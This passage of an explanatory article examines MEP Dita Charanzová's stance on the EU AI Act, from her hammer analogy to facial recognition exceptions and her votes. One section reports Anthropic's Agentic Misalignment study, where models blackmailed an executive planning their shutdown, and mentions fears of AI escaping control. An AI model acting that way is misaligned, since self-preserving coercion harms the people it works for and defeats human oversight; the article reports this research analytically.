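### The rules after the 2026 Digital Omnibus

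In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. Parliament adopted the text agreed with national governments on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Charanzová had left Parliament two years earlier, so she had no vote on it.

Much of the Omnibus serves the same aim as her amendment on undue burdens. For example, firms must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge, according to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Some concessions for SMEs now also apply to slightly larger companies.

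Under *Article 4a*, the adapter may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in the hiring tool, if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. This makes it easier for the adapter to find a fault inherited from the model, but not to get the developer to fix it.

The Omnibus left the developers' basic duties in place. According to the Council of the EU (2026), negotiators in late April still had to divide supervision between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities in cases where one company makes both a model and the system built on it. In the hiring example, the firms are separate, so the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the adapter.

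The timing is now nearly the reverse of what 404 implied. Duties for developers of new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the adapter can sell its tool without meeting the requirements that were meant to protect applicants under 404.

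## Her case for AI as an opportunity, and the dispute over facial recognition

A year after her amendments, Charanzová gave her general view of AI in a short plenary speech on 13 June 2023, when Parliament debated its position on the AI Act the day before the vote. "I do not think AI is a risk, but a chance," she said, according to the European Parliament's *An Gníomh um an Intleacht Shaorga (díospóireacht)* (2023). She expected AI to help cure cancer, solve problems faster and fight crimes such as terrorism.

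Charanzová argued, roughly, that AI is a tool, and people can use any tool well or badly. She thought misuse was a reason for guidelines but not for a ban, since people sometimes hurt themselves with hammers, but nobody would outlaw hammers and "stop building houses" because of it. Nobody would have developed electricity, cars or aeroplanes without accepting some risk, so she thought Europe should accept some risk from AI and develop it at home.

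### Whether anyone wanted to ban the hammer

Several speakers, including Svenja Hahn, who negotiated the Act for Charanzová's group, agreed with her that the opportunity and the risk lay in how people applied AI. But Hahn concluded that some applications had to be illegal. The hammer comparison doesn't refute that, because the law lets people own hammers but forbids them to hit each other. The text before Parliament similarly banned particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, and not AI itself.

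Charanzová may have meant an open letter from March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Francesca Donato, an Italian MEP who belonged to no group, mentioned it in the same debate. Or Charanzová may have meant the proposed ban on live facial recognition, which would explain why she brought up terrorism. Her argument is somewhat persuasive against a pause, because a pause would also hold back people who would use the technology well. It is much weaker against a ban on a single use, because she would need to show that this use does more good than harm.

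Charanzová also treated "risk" and "chance" as alternatives, which few of her opponents did. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate MEP who wanted stricter rules, said the next day that AI could be "an opportunity for growth" but that people also had to consider the risks, according to the European Pirate Party's *Historic vote* (2023). Clare Daly, an Irish MEP from the Left group, was one of the few who rejected the optimism altogether, telling MEPs not to believe the hype and predicting that AI would be used for surveillance and control.

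### Aeroplanes and the risk of extinction

Alexandra Geese, the German Green who had argued with Charanzová over the Digital Services Act, also compared AI with aeroplanes but drew a different lesson. She said half of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw a 10 per cent chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Few people would board a plane with those odds, she said, which was why aviation had safety rules.

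Geese somewhat overstated the survey's findings. About half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, but most of those invited did not answer.

Even a much lower figure would be a problem for Charanzová's argument from history. Early aeroplanes killed pilots and passengers, but society could bear this because each crash did limited damage, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Nobody could learn from a disaster on the scale Geese described, so the success of earlier technologies is poor evidence that trial and error would be safe here. Charanzová's argument works better for most of what the AI Act covers, such as faulty hiring software, where an authority can find the fault and make the firm correct it.

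Barry Andrews, an Irish member of Charanzová's own group, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI was an existential threat to humanity. Andrews added that AI had not created nuclear weapons or genocide, and that people were capable of moral collapse without it. He concluded that the law should focus on AI's intended use rather than the technology itself. That is close to Charanzová's position, but it doesn't follow easily from Hinton's warning. Hinton feared that very capable systems might escape human control whatever their users intended, and rules based on intended use do little to prevent that.

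The next speaker after Charanzová, the Polish conservative Elżbieta Kruk, said that Europe could not risk losing control of its civilisation. Charanzová had not mentioned the subject. She appears to have made no public statement on loss of control or the dangers of more advanced AI, during her time in Parliament or since. Her silence in the debate is weak evidence of her opinion, because speakers had only a minute or so. Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, had also opened the debate by saying that Parliament was responding to existing risks, not futuristic ones.

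### A tool that chooses its own steps

In 2023, most AI could fairly be compared to a hammer, which does nothing until somebody swings it, since a chatbot answered when someone asked it a question. The comparison fits AI agents less well, because they carry out a task in many steps and choose the steps themselves. If you ask an agent to manage your email, you set the aim, but the software determines which messages it opens and what it sends.

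*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models in roles like this, giving them harmless business tasks at invented companies. In one test, company emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave at work. But the test does show that a system can do harm when its user has asked for nothing harmful, a case that Charanzová's distinction between good use and misuse doesn't cover.

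This objection weakens her comparison more than it weakens her conclusion. One can still prefer rules to bans for a tool that acts on its own, but the rules have to cover how developers build and test it as well as how people use it. She might well have agreed, since she said in the speech that people should go on developing "better and safer tools".

### The responsibility of developers

She came closer to this view in the Czech press. On 14 June 2023, CNN Prima News quoted her as saying that the EU rules gave developers a clear instruction to feel responsible for what they create. She added that one aim of the rules was to increase consumers' trust in AI. These seem to be her main comments on AI in the Czech media, and she does not appear to have made any there since leaving office.

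The speech and the interview are consistent if the hammer is treated as a product, because a manufacturer is responsible for a head that flies off but not for a customer who hits his thumb. Charanzová had just finished negotiating a product safety law, so she knew this distinction. Her remark about developers is harder to reconcile with amendment 404, which would have left developers of general-purpose models with few duties.

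Dragoş Tudorache, the other rapporteur and a member of her group, said in the debate that it was the right time to regulate because AI was having a profound impact and hoping that companies would regulate themselves was not enough. He also expected the law to make European start-ups more competitive by increasing trust in their products. Charanzová's comment about consumers' trust suggests a similar view, but in plenary she said only that guidelines were necessary and that "banning innovation goes far too far".

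Others worried more about the burden of regulation. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, said fear had driven many of the proposals, and he asked for more exemptions for small firms. Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian from Charanzová's group, warned against unnecessary limits because Europe was already behind.

Both sides have a point. A hospital may buy diagnostic software sooner if it knows someone has tested it, but a start-up has to pay for the tests before it has sold anything. Charanzová's amendments on sandboxes and small firms dealt with the start-up's problem.

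### Live facial recognition in public places

The sharpest dispute in the debate was over police use of live facial recognition, which has to scan everyone who passes the camera to find anyone on a police list.

Charanzová told CNN Prima News that facial recognition brought privacy and security into conflict, and that "we need" it for child abductions and terrorist threats. This put her at odds with her group's negotiator, Hahn, who told Parliament that the technology was very practical for unlocking a phone, but that its use for surveillance in public spaces was familiar from China and had no place in the EU. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* placed their group, Renew Europe, with the groups to its left on this issue, against the centre-right European People's Party (EPP).

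Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch MEP from the EPP, made the best case for Charanzová's side. He said that 76 per cent of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. Software can compare a child's photograph with images from hundreds of cameras almost at once, whereas officers might need hours to watch the footage. The EPP said it wanted only targeted exceptions, and its Polish member Krzysztof Hetman insisted that an independent court should authorise each use. Lenaers's figure shows why speed matters, but he gave no estimate of how many children the cameras would save.

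Kolaja asked MEPs to imagine the worst politician in their country and consider whether that person should have "a remote control to such spying". This is a strong objection even to a narrow exception, because police can only find a child within three hours if the cameras and software are already in place across the city. A later government would inherit them and could search for protesters by changing the list of people the system looks for.

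Patrick Breyer, of the German Pirate Party, added that courts are always looking for thousands of people, so the exceptions could justify constant scanning. He also said that up to 99 per cent of the people the systems flagged were innocent. Even fairly accurate software can produce a figure like that. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, one of them is an abducted child, and the software wrongly flags one person in every thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct one, so about 99 per cent of its alerts will be wrong.

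The police might gladly check 100 false alarms to find a child. But if they search for thousands of suspects at once, each passer-by can be mistaken for any of them, and far more innocent people may have to explain themselves to an officer.

Amnesty International (2023) went further than Kolaja and argued that no safeguard could make remote biometric identification compatible with human rights law. That seems too strong for a judge-approved search for one child in one station on one evening. Kolaja's objection is harder to answer, because a judge can limit a particular search but can't control what a future government does with the equipment.

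Charanzová's position is also hard to reconcile with her views on online privacy. She had opposed making platforms check everything that users upload, and signed an amendment against even targeted surveillance of private communication. Live facial recognition checks every passer-by, much as an upload filter checks every post. She could have replied that a search for a child is brief and local while a filter runs permanently, but she did not make that argument in the debate or in her published remarks to CNN Prima News.

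### Amendments 375 and 546

Her June 2022 amendments on biometric identification, 375 and 546, changed only non-binding recitals, so it is hard to tell from them how wide she wanted the police exceptions to be.

She did not need to propose exceptions at that stage because the Commission's draft already contained them. It let police use live identification to search for missing children and other victims, to prevent terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life, and to find people suspected of serious crimes.

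Parliament's committees removed these exceptions in May 2023. Their text banned live identification in public places altogether. It also banned identification from recorded footage, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*, 2023). MEPs from all seven political groups had agreed to the deal, according to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), but the EPP asked the plenary to vote separately on exceptions.

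The plenary kept the full ban on 14 June by 335 votes to 235, Euronews (2023) reported. In *Safe and innovative AI rules*, the group's statement on the vote, Martens-Preiss quotes Hahn calling the result "a liberal win". Charanzová defended the exceptions in the Czech press on the same day as the vote.

### What the final Act allows

National governments wanted the exceptions back, and the final Act restored them in modified form. Police may use live identification in public places to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.

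The Act also allows police to look for suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. These include murder and armed robbery, but also drug trafficking and environmental crime. This goes well beyond the two cases Charanzová mentioned and lends some support to the warning that Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative, gave in the debate that exceptions for terrorists and missing children would lead to exceptions for other suspects.

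If someone abducted a child near Prague's main station, the police could use live identification only if Czech law permitted it, because the Act lets each country forbid it or set stricter conditions. They would first have to assess the effects on fundamental rights and, normally, register the system in an EU database. They would also need permission from a court or an independent authority, with limits on the time, place and people sought.

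In an emergency, the police can start using facial recognition at once, but they must ask a court for permission within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. A match alone can't justify a decision that harms someone's legal position, so an officer who receives an alert about a man with a child has to check who they are before acting.

These rules address Lenaers's concern about speed and much of Breyer's concern about constant scanning. They do less to address Kolaja's concern about the worst politician misusing the cameras, because the main safeguards are national laws and courts, and a government that wanted to misuse the cameras would probably try to weaken both.

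The Act's rules are looser for recorded footage than for live identification. Police can use facial recognition on recordings to search for a suspect if they request authorisation within 48 hours. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a possible suspect from evidence linked to the crime. These conditions are among the high-risk duties that the 2026 Omnibus postponed to December 2027. The ban on live identification, with its exceptions, has applied since February 2025.

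### How she voted on the Act

Charanzová abstained when the two committees adopted their text on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's record shows 83 votes for, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Among Renew members, 14 voted for the text, and only Andrus Ansip and the Danish MEP Morten Løkkegaard abstained with her.

In the plenary on 14 June, MEPs adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban*. It is unclear how Charanzová voted that day. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists more than two dozen votes on parts of the text, several on banned practices, but without names. Her group's position is not a reliable guide to her votes because she had already departed from it in committee.

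According to the European Parliament's results, she voted for the final Act on 13 March 2024. By then, several MEPs who had disagreed over facial recognition had changed their votes on the law as a whole.

| MEP | Committee text with a full ban on live identification, May 2023 | Final Act with exceptions for police, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Charanzová (Renew) | Abstained | For |
| Ansip (Renew) | Abstained | For |
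| Løkkegaard (Renew) | Abstained | For |
| Tudorache (Renew) | For | For |
| Hahn (Renew) | For | Abstained |
| Kolaja (Pirate) | For | Against |
| Breyer (Pirate) | For | Against |

The pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that facial recognition mattered to Charanzová's votes. The negotiators had also relaxed the duties on most developers of general-purpose AI between the two votes, and both she and Ansip had signed amendment 404. Either change could have won her over.

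Parliament approved the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records that 80 of the 89 Renew members who took part voted for it. Czech MEPs were more divided, with 11 voting for the law, 5 against and 4 abstaining. All three Czech Pirates voted against it.
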